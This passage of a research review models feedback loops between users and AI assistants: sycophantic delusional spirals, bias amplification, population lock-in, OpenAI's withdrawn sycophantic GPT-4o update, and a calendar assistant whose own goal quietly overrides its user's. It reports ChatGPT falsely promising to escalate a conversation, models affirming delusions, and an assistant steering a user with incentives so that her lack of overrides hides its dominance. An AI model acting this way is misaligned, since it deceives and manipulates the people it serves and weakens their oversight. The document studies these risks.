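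Chandra and colleagues also combined the remedies by pairing informed users with a truthful sycophant. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when *π* was 0.2 or higher, and the truthful sycophant misled informed users more often than the one that invented facts did. The researchers suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces for the user to detect.

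Warnings help real users less than they help the ideal user. Over weeks of talking with ChatGPT, Allan Brooks came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. He suspected at one point that it was flattering him, but he continued. Adler (2025) went through his transcripts, which run to over a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Brooks finally tried to correct the assistant through the assistant itself, by asking ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI. The attempt failed because ChatGPT falsely assured him that it would escalate the conversation for review.

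### Two stable beliefs

An ideal Bayesian forgets nothing, so in the terms of the one-line model *r* is 1 and any agreement amplifies the belief, with only new evidence to oppose it. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, model a user whose convictions weaken by themselves. Let *H* be the log-odds of the delusional view. If the user has no initial leaning either way, it changes according to

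d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H* − *k*ₛ*μ*

plus random noise. In this equation, *r* is the rate at which the user wavers between the two views, and no longer the share retained. The term 2*r* sinh *H* pulls her back toward uncertainty, and grows steeply as she becomes surer. The feedback gain *a* is the assistant's tendency to echo her multiplied by her own liking for flattery. The last term is outside evidence, where *μ* is how strongly it favours the truth and *k*ₛ is how much weight she gives it.

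Near *H* = 0, sinh *H* is almost equal to *H*, so without evidence the deviation changes at a rate of about (*a* − 2*r*)*H*. It dies out if *a* is below 2*r* and grows if *a* is above 2*r*. The one-line model has the same kind of threshold, where feedback balances forgetting, but here growth stops once the pull toward uncertainty catches up. Above the threshold there are two stable beliefs, one on each side of *H* = 0, and a small initial leaning or noise determines which one the user ends up with.

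Solving the equation for *r* = 0.5, where the threshold is *a* = 1, shows how the delusional belief becomes harder to escape. The last column gives the smallest steady push, *k*ₛ*μ*, that makes this belief unstable.

| Feedback gain *a* | Confidence at which the belief settles | Push needed to dislodge it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 84% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 94% | 2.46 |

Doubling the gain from 1.5 to 3 raises the user's confidence by only 10 points, but she needs more than seven times as much evidence to get out of the spiral. Someone who judged the danger by how sure she sounds would underestimate it.

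The equation also shows why citing sources may not help. If the assistant picks evidence to suit the user, *μ* becomes −*bH*, where *b* measures how strongly it selects. The evidence term then adds to the feedback, making the total gain *a* + *k*ₛ*b*, so the loop gets stronger the more she trusts the sources. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that any user could test for this by starting several separate conversations from a neutral position, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others, and seeing whether the assistant supplies evidence for both.

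Nobody has measured *a* or *r* for a real person, so the model shows what kinds of outcome are possible but not who is at risk. It also includes only the user and the assistant, whereas most people can ask a friend. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), by the same team, adds other people. In its simulated network, everyone talks to an assistant and is also drawn toward their neighbours' views. A few well-connected people, the teachers, start out mistaken but learn the truth at a steady rate. After a critical time, they pull the average belief of the others out of the delusional state. The model assumes that the teachers ignore social pressure, so it doesn't show whether the people around a user would be misled too.

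Friends can correct a user's beliefs only if some of them still look things up, and they can also weaken the user's own checking. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated users check the AI less when they see others relying on it without checking. As this social influence rose from zero to 0.6 on the model's scale, the share of verified use fell from 29% to 0.2%.

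### Evidence from long conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for two-way influence in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusional episodes while using chatbots. An LLM labelled whether each of the 390,447 messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influence each other fitted the data significantly better than one without any influence from the chatbot on the person.

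A delusional message from the person had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect faded within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the person was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's effect on itself. On average, its earlier messages raised the log-odds that it would send another delusional message by 1.09, compared with 0.24 for the person's messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning between pushes.

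The conversation so far is therefore an important part of the state. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found something similar in small tests on recent models, most of them on Claude Haiku 5.5. The models correctly criticised delusional claims in isolation. In a long conversation, a correction led them to push back somewhat, but within a few turns they went back to affirming the claims. In an ordinary chatbot, a new conversation would clear this part of the state. An always-on assistant that remembers the user might carry it over, though neither study tested that.

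Whether chatbots cause delusions is unsettled. One series of messages can help predict another without causing it, and Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical. Their 19 participants had also volunteered because they felt harmed. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Morrin notes that people have long had delusions about radios, satellites and implanted chips, which did not respond to them. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study at a large medical centre where 61% of the cases were people in their first episode of psychosis. This is at least as consistent with chatbots worsening an illness already under way as with chatbots starting one. How often ordinary conversations distort beliefs is a separate question.

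### Biases that pass through a machine

Researchers can run experiments on errors milder than delusions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" for 53% of all the sets. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

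A new group of people, who started out with almost no bias, then judged the faces and saw the network's answer after each of their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's gradually shifted, and by the last block of trials they were choosing "sad" 61% of the time. This shift did not occur when other people took the network's place throughout.

The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy, and a network that can't predict individual answers well can still gain accuracy by favouring the more common one. The network reproduced a 3-point bias when it was added to correct labels, but classified every set as sad when the same bias was added to random labels. People's beliefs about the network also mattered, since those who thought it was another person reached only 55%.

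In a related task, participants estimated how many dots were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased, and an accurate one made them more accurate. Participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally. People who don't notice an influence can't easily correct for it. But the result also means that the loop can improve people's judgement as readily as it can worsen it.

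The bias grew from 3 points in the first group to 11 in the last block of the second. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they didn't retrain the network on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias keeps growing after one pass through the loop.

### Lock-in across a population

Commercial models do go through this loop repeatedly, once with each retraining. Qiu, He and colleagues propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this could fix a whole population on a false belief. In their model, one LLM and *N* − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements and consults the LLM, which forms its estimate from the users' beliefs. The LLM gives each user's belief a weight *λ*₁, and each user gives the LLM's belief a weight *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means the other's belief counts as much as one's own.

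The users treat the LLM as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence again and again. Suppose the LLM's belief carries a certain amount of confidence. Each user adopts *λ*₂ of it, and the LLM then takes *λ*₁ of that back from every user, so one round trip multiplies the confidence by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1

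the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while the evidence from new measurements accumulates only steadily. The errors in the earliest measurements then dominate for good. Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold the group is certain to settle on a false value, and that at or below it the group finds the truth.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give less weight to a source as the group behind it grows, which would make the condition harder to meet. For a single user with her own assistant, *λ*₁*λ*₂ must be above 1, so at least one of them would have to trust the other's belief more than its own. This is demanding, but a user who defers to an assistant that learns mainly from her could come close.

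They also simulated the process in ordinary language. A hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on four topics from a debating forum and consulted an authority that secretly summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the agents were language models, not people, and they received no new evidence that could have changed their opinions.

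Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. They sorted the concepts in users' messages into a tree and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts typically lie. For moral, political and religious concepts, diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions appeared to reduce diversity on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

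The strength of this design is that a sudden change on the day of a switch is harder to explain by slow social trends. But Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and they call the evidence early-stage. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. Using a narrower range of concepts is also different from holding a false belief, so the WildChat data support at most one step of the hypothesis.

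### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

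The tests before launch didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' ratings. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later, and began restoring the old version on 28 April. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

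In control terms, OpenAI was using a sensor that the loop affects. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (2026), a review, cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic answers made people trust and prefer a model more. If flattery raises the ratings, training on ratings produces more flattery, and the resulting model will pass a test based on ratings.

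The withdrawal is also a reason to doubt models of spirals that hold sycophancy constant, since a developer can notice the problem and reduce it within days. It is hard to say how much sycophancy remains. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough guide to *π*, from tests by Fanous and colleagues on models available in 2025. Batista and Griffiths cite a narrower figure from the same tests, in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases. Neither figure measures *π* directly, but the first is above the one-in-six threshold calculated earlier and the second is below it. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) find in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use the word for anything from excessive praise to agreeing with false claims, which makes such rates difficult to compare.

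Removing the reward for agreement may not be enough either. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look reliable and users who aren't sure how reliable it is. If users check surprising answers more often than expected ones, they check an answer less when it is close to their own view. When the company advertises high enough precision, this alone gives it an incentive to flatter users. Checking every answer equally doesn't produce honesty in this analysis, because the company then has an incentive to exaggerate instead. The incentive to flatter fades only as the model becomes as precise as the company advertises. The calendar assistant could have the same problem if its user checks only the bookings that look odd to her, because she would be rewarding it for making bookings that look normal.

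## Whose setpoint dominates when two goals conflict

A flattering assistant mostly follows its user, but one with its own target can pull against her even if everything it reports is true. In the calendar example, the user wants 40 working hours a week and the assistant aims for 50. Even a stable pair may settle much closer to 50 than to 40. The party whose setpoint is closer to this resting point dominates. Dominance is a matter of degree, and it can differ from formal control, since a user who gives all the instructions may still end up working close to the 50 hours the assistant aims for.

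### A weighted average

The calendar rests where the two corrections cancel:

*kH*(40 − *x*) + *kA*(50 − *x*) = 0

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (40*kH* + 50*kA*)/(*kH* + *kA*)

The calendar settles at the average of the two setpoints, weighted by the gains. Suppose the user's target is 40 hours and her gain *kH* is 0.1, while the assistant's target is 50 hours and its gain *kA* is 0.4. The assistant supplies 80% of the combined gain, so the calendar settles 80% of the way from her target to the assistant's, at 48 hours. Both keep editing, but their changes cancel. In each round she removes 0.8 hours, which is 10% of the 8 hours above her target, and the assistant adds 0.8 hours, which is 40% of the 2 hours below its own.

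Doubling both gains would leave the calendar at 48, because only their ratio matters. She can bring it closer to 40 by correcting harder, but the stability limits keep it well above 40. With current figures, the combined gain has to stay below 2, so if *kA* is 0.4, hers has to stay below 1.6 and the calendar settles above 42. With week-old figures, the combined gain has to stay below 1 and the calendar settles above 44. Lowering the assistant's gain works much better. If it fell to 0.025 and hers stayed at 0.1, the calendar would settle at 42 and she would be removing only 0.2 hours per round.

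Other influences also shift the resting point. With the original gains, a manager who adds an hour of meetings every round moves it from 48 to 50 hours. The assistant then has no error left to correct, and the user's edits only offset the manager's invitations. A calendar that stays at 50 hours is therefore weak evidence of the assistant's target.

### Eight actions for each of hers

The formula gives each party one correction per round, but an assistant that never stops running can make many more. Suppose it acts every three hours while the user edits once a day, and each action removes the same share *g* of the error. Once the pattern repeats daily, the day's corrections must add up to zero. The share *g* multiplies every one of them and drops out, which leaves

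average *x* = (1 × 40 + 8 × 50)/9 ≈ 48.9

where the average covers the calendar's values just before each of the nine actions. The two parties correct equally strongly, but the assistant gets eight times the weight.

Stronger edits can make her influence look larger than it is. If each action, hers or the assistant's, removes half the error, she cuts the calendar from 50 hours to 45 each morning, but it is back at 50 by the next morning. If each action removes a tenth, the calendar moves only between 48.4 and 49.3 hours. The average is 48.9 hours in both cases. Even if she corrected her whole error every day, an assistant that removed a tenth of its own error eight times a day would bring the calendar back to 45.7 hours by her next edit.

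A cap on the total change per day prevents this, but a cap on the size of each change doesn't, because many small changes add up. Collecting the assistant's changes into one nightly proposal also helps if the proposal is smaller than the eight changes it replaces combined. These figures are illustrative, and real users don't edit on a timetable, but the advantage of acting more often doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

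### Corrections that accumulate

In all these cases the assistant stops short of 50 hours. Its correction depends only on the current error, and an error of 2 hours produces just enough bookings to offset her edits. Integral action removes this remaining error. The controller keeps a running total of past errors and adds a fraction of it to each correction, so the correction keeps growing as long as any error persists. Cruise control can hold a car's speed on a hill this way.

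If only the assistant has integral action, the calendar can settle only at 50, because at any other value the assistant's running total of error would still be changing. If the user's gain is 0.1, she removes 1 hour every round and the assistant puts it back. If she raises her gain to 0.5, the calendar dips for a while and then returns to 50, where she now removes 5 hours per round. An assistant could acquire something like integral action without anyone planning it, for example if every week below target added another note to its memory that she needs help filling her time. If only the user had integral action, the calendar would settle at 40 instead, though people tend to tire of making the same correction.

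When both parties have integral action, no resting point satisfies both. Suppose both have gains of 0.4 and both add a tenth of each round's error to their running totals. The calendar starts at 45 hours. The user has time to remove at most 6 hours per round, while the assistant can add up to 20:

| Round | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 45 | 45 | 45 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
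| Hours she removes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hours the assistant adds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

For the first eight rounds the total stays at 45, although the amount of editing triples. Then the user reaches the limit of her authority, and the calendar moves to the assistant's target. While the total stays constant, the two corrections have to be equal in size, so the party with the smaller limit always reaches it first. A higher gain would not have changed the outcome for her. She can take the stronger step of pausing the assistant, but then she loses its help.

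Powers, whose 1973 book treats people as control systems, described the same kind of conflict in a passage that the LessWrong review *Behavior* quotes. Two systems control the same quantity, but their reference levels are far apart. If both are sensitive to error, both push as hard as they can whenever the quantity is between those levels. If their maximum efforts are about equal, the efforts cancel, and any moderate disturbance moves the quantity unopposed until it nears one of the levels. The system with that level then relaxes, and the other pushes the quantity back. Powers writes that the pair acts like a single system with a "virtual reference level" in the middle, surrounded by a zone with almost no control.

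The calendar would behave this way if the assistant could also add no more than 6 hours per round. Both parties would be at their limits from round 8, so if a manager added 2 hours, the calendar would go from 45 to 47 hours and stay there. Equal authority produces a compromise that neither party can protect from outside changes. Powers illustrated his argument with someone who wants to be both agreeable and assertive and manages neither. The description is plausible, but it doesn't test the argument.

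Experiments on pairs of people show that separate controllers can get stuck in poor outcomes. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had two players compete for control in movement tasks while trying to minimise their effort. One task corresponded to a rope-pulling game and another to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better by cooperating but each is tempted not to. The pairs mostly ended up at a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions that neither player can improve on by changing only their own. Cooperative solutions emerged when one person played both sides with two hands, so people could evidently find the better outcome when they bore all the effort themselves.

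### Two field experiments with thermostats

Smart thermostats let researchers study literal setpoints in people's homes. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with a total of 1,385 volunteer households in California. A random subset received a free programmable thermostat that they could also control remotely, and the rest kept their old one. Over 18 months, the researchers collected more than 16 million hourly electricity readings and nearly 700,000 daily gas readings.

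Engineering estimates of the savings from smart thermostats were 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. In the experiments, the thermostats reduced electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%, and neither change was statistically significant. Households overrode their scheduled temperatures nearly 1.7 times a day on average, typically choosing a less efficient temperature. Schedules varied a lot, but on average they matched official energy-saving recommendations.

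Brandon and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour undid the savings. When they compared only the households that chose efficient settings with the control group, they reproduced the engineers' predictions. They caution that this comparison isn't causal, because households chose their settings after receiving the thermostat, and those that chose efficient ones may have differed in other ways. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the savings were missing, but weaker evidence that overrides were the reason. The conflict was also partly within the household, since people were overriding schedules they could set themselves.

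*Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Ontario that had a different result. It studied households that already had an Ecobee thermostat, most of which paid more for electricity at busy times. The company had developed a feature that cools the home while electricity is cheap and raises the setpoint by 1 to 4 degrees Fahrenheit while it is expensive. In August 2019, Ecobee encouraged a random group of owners to turn the feature on. The analysis covers 1,319 thermostats in this group and 814 in a control group.

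The feature cut the air conditioner's running time by about 44 minutes, or 88%, during the peak hours from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. The average gap between the temperature people preferred and the one they experienced grew by only 0.20 to 0.25 degrees, mainly in homes where someone was usually in during the day. The feature saved 22 to 29 Canadian cents per household per day. People rarely overrode it, and when they did, it was usually after the gap had grown quickly. An override cancelled that day's savings. Blonz and colleagues also found no sign that people turned the feature off in the longer run.

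The automated setpoint dominated at peak times in Ontario, while the household's immediate choice often prevailed in California. The results are compatible because Brandon and colleagues compared Californians who had a new device with people who didn't, whereas Blonz and colleagues tested one feature among Ontario households that had owned the device for at least a year. The Ontario households could save money by tolerating a warmer room, and two thirds of them had no increase in discomfort. Rare overrides could still reflect inattention, or people coming to want the temperature they got. Blonz and colleagues argue against a pure default effect because people overrode the setting when the room became uncomfortable.

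Users of the Ecobee feature can also choose how far it may move their setpoint, on a slider from 1 (no adjustments) to 5. This limits the gap between the two goals rather than the strength of the corrections. If a similar rule kept the calendar assistant's target within 2 hours of the user's, their corrections could cancel only between 40 and 42 hours, whatever their gains and however often the assistant acted. Integral action could then bring the calendar to 42 but no further. The assistant would need to know the user's target to follow this rule. The default limit also matters, since Ecobee set the slider to 4 unless users changed it.

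### Three learning rules, sixty people

The calendar formula assumes that both parties correct in a fixed way. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested what happens when the machine learns and people respond. They ran three online experiments with 20 people each. Participants moved a cursor to choose a number *h* while the machine chose a number *m*, which they couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed the participant's cost, and the instruction was to make the bar as small as possible. The cost was

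*cH* = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − ⅓*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

and the machine had a cost of its own to minimise:

*cM* = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

The person would do best with *h* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.7, and the machine with both numbers at 0. Unlike in the calendar, each party controls only its own number, but how well each does depends on both numbers.

**Following the person.** In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly moved *m* in the direction that lowered its own cost, a method called gradient descent:

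next *m* = *m* + *α*(*h* − *m*)

The experiment used seven adaptation rates *α* between 0 and 1. At 0, the machine held *m* at −0.2. The person's best reply is then also −0.2, which gives the Nash equilibrium of this game. At 1, the machine copied the person's number at once, so moving the cursor changed both numbers together and the bar was smallest at 0.2. People's choices shifted from about −0.2 to about 0.2 as the machine adapted faster. The outcome at 0.2 is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one party, here the person, leads by choosing an action with the other's reply in mind.

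With these values in the cost functions, the person's cost fell from 0.144 to 0.080, while the machine's stayed at 0.020. Acting faster helped the calendar assistant because both parties were editing the same number, but in this game a faster machine was easier to lead. Chasnov and colleagues point out that changing the rate would not have changed the outcome if people had also used simple gradient descent, which treats the other party's number as fixed. People must have taken the machine's reactions into account, at least by trial and error.

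**Predicting the person's reaction.** In the second experiment, the machine set its number using a policy, a rule based on the person's number. The policy was *m* = *Lh*, with the slope *L* starting at 1. The machine ran trials in pairs, adding a small constant to *m* in one trial of each pair. It estimated how strongly the person reacted by dividing the change in *h* by the change in *m*. It then adopted the slope that would be best for it if that reaction stayed the same, and repeated the process over ten pairs of trials.

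People's reactions changed as they adjusted to each new slope. In theory, this process ends in a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each party correctly anticipates how the other will react and responds as well as it can. The slope should approach 1.35, with *h* near 0.28 and *m* near 0.37. The machine's final slope and people's final reactions were statistically indistinguishable from the prediction, though the numbers they played stopped slightly short of it. At the predicted point, the person's cost is 0.060 and the machine's is 0.043, so the machine's attempt to anticipate people more than doubled its own cost and lowered theirs.

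In the third experiment, the machine again used the policy *m* = *Lh*, but the two trials in each pair had slightly different slopes. The machine compared its cost in the two trials and moved the slope in the direction of lower cost. After ten pairs, people's numbers and the machine's were statistically indistinguishable from 0, the machine's optimum. Compared with the start of the experiment, the machine's theoretical cost fell from 0.020 to 0, and the person's rose from 0.080 to 0.096.

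| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine holds still (Nash) | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Machine copies at once (person leads) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly anticipates the other | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine tunes its slope | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's ideal, not reached | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 |

The costs in the table are calculated from the two formulas, not averaged from experiments. They show that who gained depends on which machines are compared. People were worse off with the slope-tuning machine than with one that copied them at once, but better off than with one that never moved.

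### How the slope-tuning machine reached its optimum

The slope-tuning machine succeeded because it set the options from which people chose the best. Once it commits to *m* = *Lh*, a person can reach only points on one line, and every such line passes through the machine's optimum at 0. The machine only has to find the line on which that point is also best for the person.

At that point, raising *h* slightly increases the person's cost at a rate of 2/15, and raising *m* lowers it at a rate of 22/75. On a line with slope *L*, each unit of *h* brings *L* units of *m* with it, so the two effects cancel when

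2/15 = (22/75)*L*, or *L* = 5/11

With this slope, moving the cursor either way makes the bar taller. The person would still benefit if *m* alone rose, but the machine raises *m* only together with *h*.

The machine measured its own cost with two slopes and kept moving toward the one with the lower cost, without ever working out these rates. A shop can similarly compare the profits from two discount schemes without knowing why customers buy. People's preferences affected the measurement through their responses. Their skill at keeping the bar small even helped the machine, because it made those responses consistent enough to measure.

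Game theorists call this outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. According to *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), the leader in such a game announces a policy that depends on the other party's response, instead of a single action, and so gains more power to steer the result. In this game, the machine has that power only if it controls something the person cares about. If the person's cost at 0 did not depend on *m*, no slope could keep the person there.

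Timing mattered too. People had 20 seconds to adjust to each slope before the machine changed it. *Deep mechanism design*, an article on using machine learning to design economic and social rules, warns that if the designer and the players adapt at similar speeds, the rules always suit the players' past behaviour and learning can become unstable. One solution it describes is to have players adapt quickly in an inner loop while the designer learns slowly in an outer loop. The slope-tuning experiment had this structure, as does a product whose users adjust within days and whose developer retrains the model every few months.

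The calendar assistant could use the same method without adding a single meeting. Suppose the user's discomfort with her hours is (*x* − 40)², and the assistant does chores for her in proportion to the hours she accepts, with help worth *v* per hour in the same units. She then minimises (*x* − 40)² − *vx*, and her best choice is

*x* = 40 + *v*/2

If *v* is 20, she chooses 50 hours herself. The assistant could find this value by trying two exchange rates and keeping the one that left the calendar closer to 50. She would have nothing to correct, so anyone who judged dominance by counting overrides would conclude she was getting her way. She might gain if the help is additional, but she loses if the assistant only makes her earn help it used to give freely.

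### From a cursor to a calendar

The results held under several changes to the game. Chasnov and colleagues repeated the slope-tuning experiment with a different starting slope and with nine different optima for the machine, and people again moved to where the machine did best. All three learning rules also gave the predicted pattern with cost functions of a different shape.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment with the gradient-descent machine to two-dimensional actions, with 30 people for each version. Slow machines again led to the Nash equilibrium and fast ones to the outcome where the person leads. In one version, participants also saw a small map of their cost at nearby cursor positions. The map shifted their choices toward the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for them. It was accurate only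 while the machine stayed still, so following it meant ignoring the machine's reaction. An assistant's forecast of what happens "if you decline this meeting" could mislead in the same way if it left out what the assistant would do next.

Isa and colleagues also simulated a game with 64 numbers for the person and 128 for the machine, and found the same shift from one equilibrium to the other. But the person was simulated too, so the result shows only that the mathematics extends to larger problems.

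Steering is harder with a calendar than in these games. A bar immediately shows participants how well each movement worked, whereas a user has no such measure and may need weeks to notice that she is overworked. If her responses are inconsistent, an assistant that compares two policies will mostly measure noise. She can also complain, read a log of the assistant's actions, or switch to another product, none of which participants could do. Chasnov and colleagues note that a person could reason about the machine's choice of policy and counter it, though the machine could then reason one level higher. They saw no such escalation, but people playing 20-second rounds against a hidden opponent had little opportunity for it.

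Other differences make steering easier. The slope-tuning machine needed only 20 trials, which would take less than three weeks at one trial per day. A developer with many users could also average out the noise by trying two policies on different groups at the same time, which a single assistant can't do. An assistant has more to offer or withhold, because it affects far more of what its user cares about than one hidden number does. These experiments show that a simple learner can steer people in this way, but not how often a commercial assistant would, because none of them used a language model or a goal that participants brought with them.

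The machine's designer can also choose a rule that favours the person, such as one that explicitly estimates the person's cost function. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot did this while helping 20 people with a wrist movement, and for a representative participant the estimate settled within about 20 seconds. Someone could inspect such an estimate and object to it, which was not possible with the slope-tuning machine because it made no estimate.

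Another option doesn't require the machine to know or estimate the cost function. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) had people shrink a circle whose size depended on one number set by the person and another set by the machine. The machine stores a guess of the best pair of numbers. In one trial it holds its own number at the guess and records what the person chooses. In another it lets its number change with the person's. If the guess is right, the person has no reason to change the machine's number. If it is wrong, the person moves that number toward a better value, which the machine uses as its next guess.

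The machine's guesses converged on the person's optimum for 80 people with one-dimensional actions, and for 60 more when one or both parties had two-dimensional actions. This machine tests slopes much as the slope-tuning machine does, but it learns from how the person responds to them rather than from its own cost function. In the simplest version, once the person's number is right, the error in the machine's number should in theory halve with every pair of trials. At one trial per day, a calendar assistant of this kind would halve its error every two days, provided that the user responded to each trial as consistently as people respond to a circle on a screen. A key limitation, according to Isa and colleagues, is that the researchers chose the cost function that participants minimised.

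## When the setpoints themselves move

In the weighted-average formula, the user keeps wanting 40 hours no matter how long she has lived with 48. But people often get used to what they have. If her setpoint drifts toward the calendar she gets, the result depends on how readily each side's setpoint shifts as well as how strongly each side corrects.

### A user who gets used to it

Let *sH* be the user's setpoint and *sA* the assistant's. The calendar follows the same rule as before:

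next *x* = *x* + *kH*(*sH* − *x*) + *kA*(*sA* − *x*)

In each round, her setpoint now also moves a share *e* of the way toward the calendar:

next *sH* = *sH* + *e*(*x* − *sH*)

Suppose the assistant's setpoint stays at 50 hours. The user's setpoint stops moving only when it equals the hours on the calendar, and she then has nothing to correct. The assistant then adds hours unopposed unless the calendar is already at 50, so the system can settle only at 50. This holds for any positive gains within the stability limits.

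The table starts at 40 hours, with *kH* = 0.1, *kA* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, like the rest of the calendar example.

| Round | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 40 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 48.9 | 49.5 | 49.9 |
| Her setpoint | 40 | 41.2 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| Hours she removes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

With a fixed setpoint of 40, she would have held the calendar at 48 and kept removing 0.8 hours per round. Here she works more and edits less, so counting her edits would again be misleading.

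Her gain affects only how long this takes. In the table, the remaining distance to 50 eventually halves about every 17 rounds. If the gains were swapped, so that she corrected four times as strongly as the assistant, the distance would halve about every 75 rounds, but the calendar would still end at 50.

Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A user with a vague idea of a reasonable week is therefore more likely to drift than one who has to collect a child at five. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with an opinionated language model also changed their views on policy issues. Neither finding gives a value for *e*. Some people resent a full calendar more the longer it lasts, which would make *e* negative.

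### When both sides yield

An assistant that learns from its user also moves its setpoint toward the calendar, at a rate *d*:

next *sA* = *sA* + *d*(*x* − *sA*)

The two setpoints and the calendar now converge on a common value, which we can find without following every round. Whenever the user's correction changes the calendar by *kH*(*sH* − *x*), her setpoint moves by *e*(*x* − *sH*). Multiplying her setpoint by *kH*/*e* makes these two changes cancel, and the same works for the assistant with *kA*/*d*. The quantity

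*x* + (*kH*/*e*)*sH* + (*kA*/*d*)*sA*

therefore never changes. At the end all three values are equal, so the final calendar is the average of the three starting values, with weights of 1, *kH*/*e* and *kA*/*d*. Each party's weight is its strength divided by its willingness to yield.

| Start at *x* = 40, *kH* = 0.1, *kA* = 0.4 | User's weight | Assistant's weight | Final calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
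| *e* = 0.05, *d* = 0.01 | 2 | 40 | 49.3 |
| *e* = 0.01, *d* = 0.05 | 10 | 8 | 44.2 |

With the rates in the top row, the user corrects a quarter as strongly as the assistant and yields five times as readily, so she gets a twentieth of its weight. If the two swap yielding rates, she gets slightly more weight than the assistant, even though the assistant still corrects four times as strongly. In both cases the editing stops and the two agree completely, so you can't tell from their agreement who moved.

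Even an assistant with no goal of its own can hold a user back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user whose values *V* adapt to changing circumstances *E*, while the assistant keeps a model *M* of those values:

d*V*/d*t* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

The assistant learns about the user at rate *λ* and pulls her toward its picture of her with strength *α*, while she learns from her circumstances at rate *w*. If her circumstances change at a constant speed *v*, her values eventually trail them by *v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*), and the assistant's model trails her values by *v*/*λ*.

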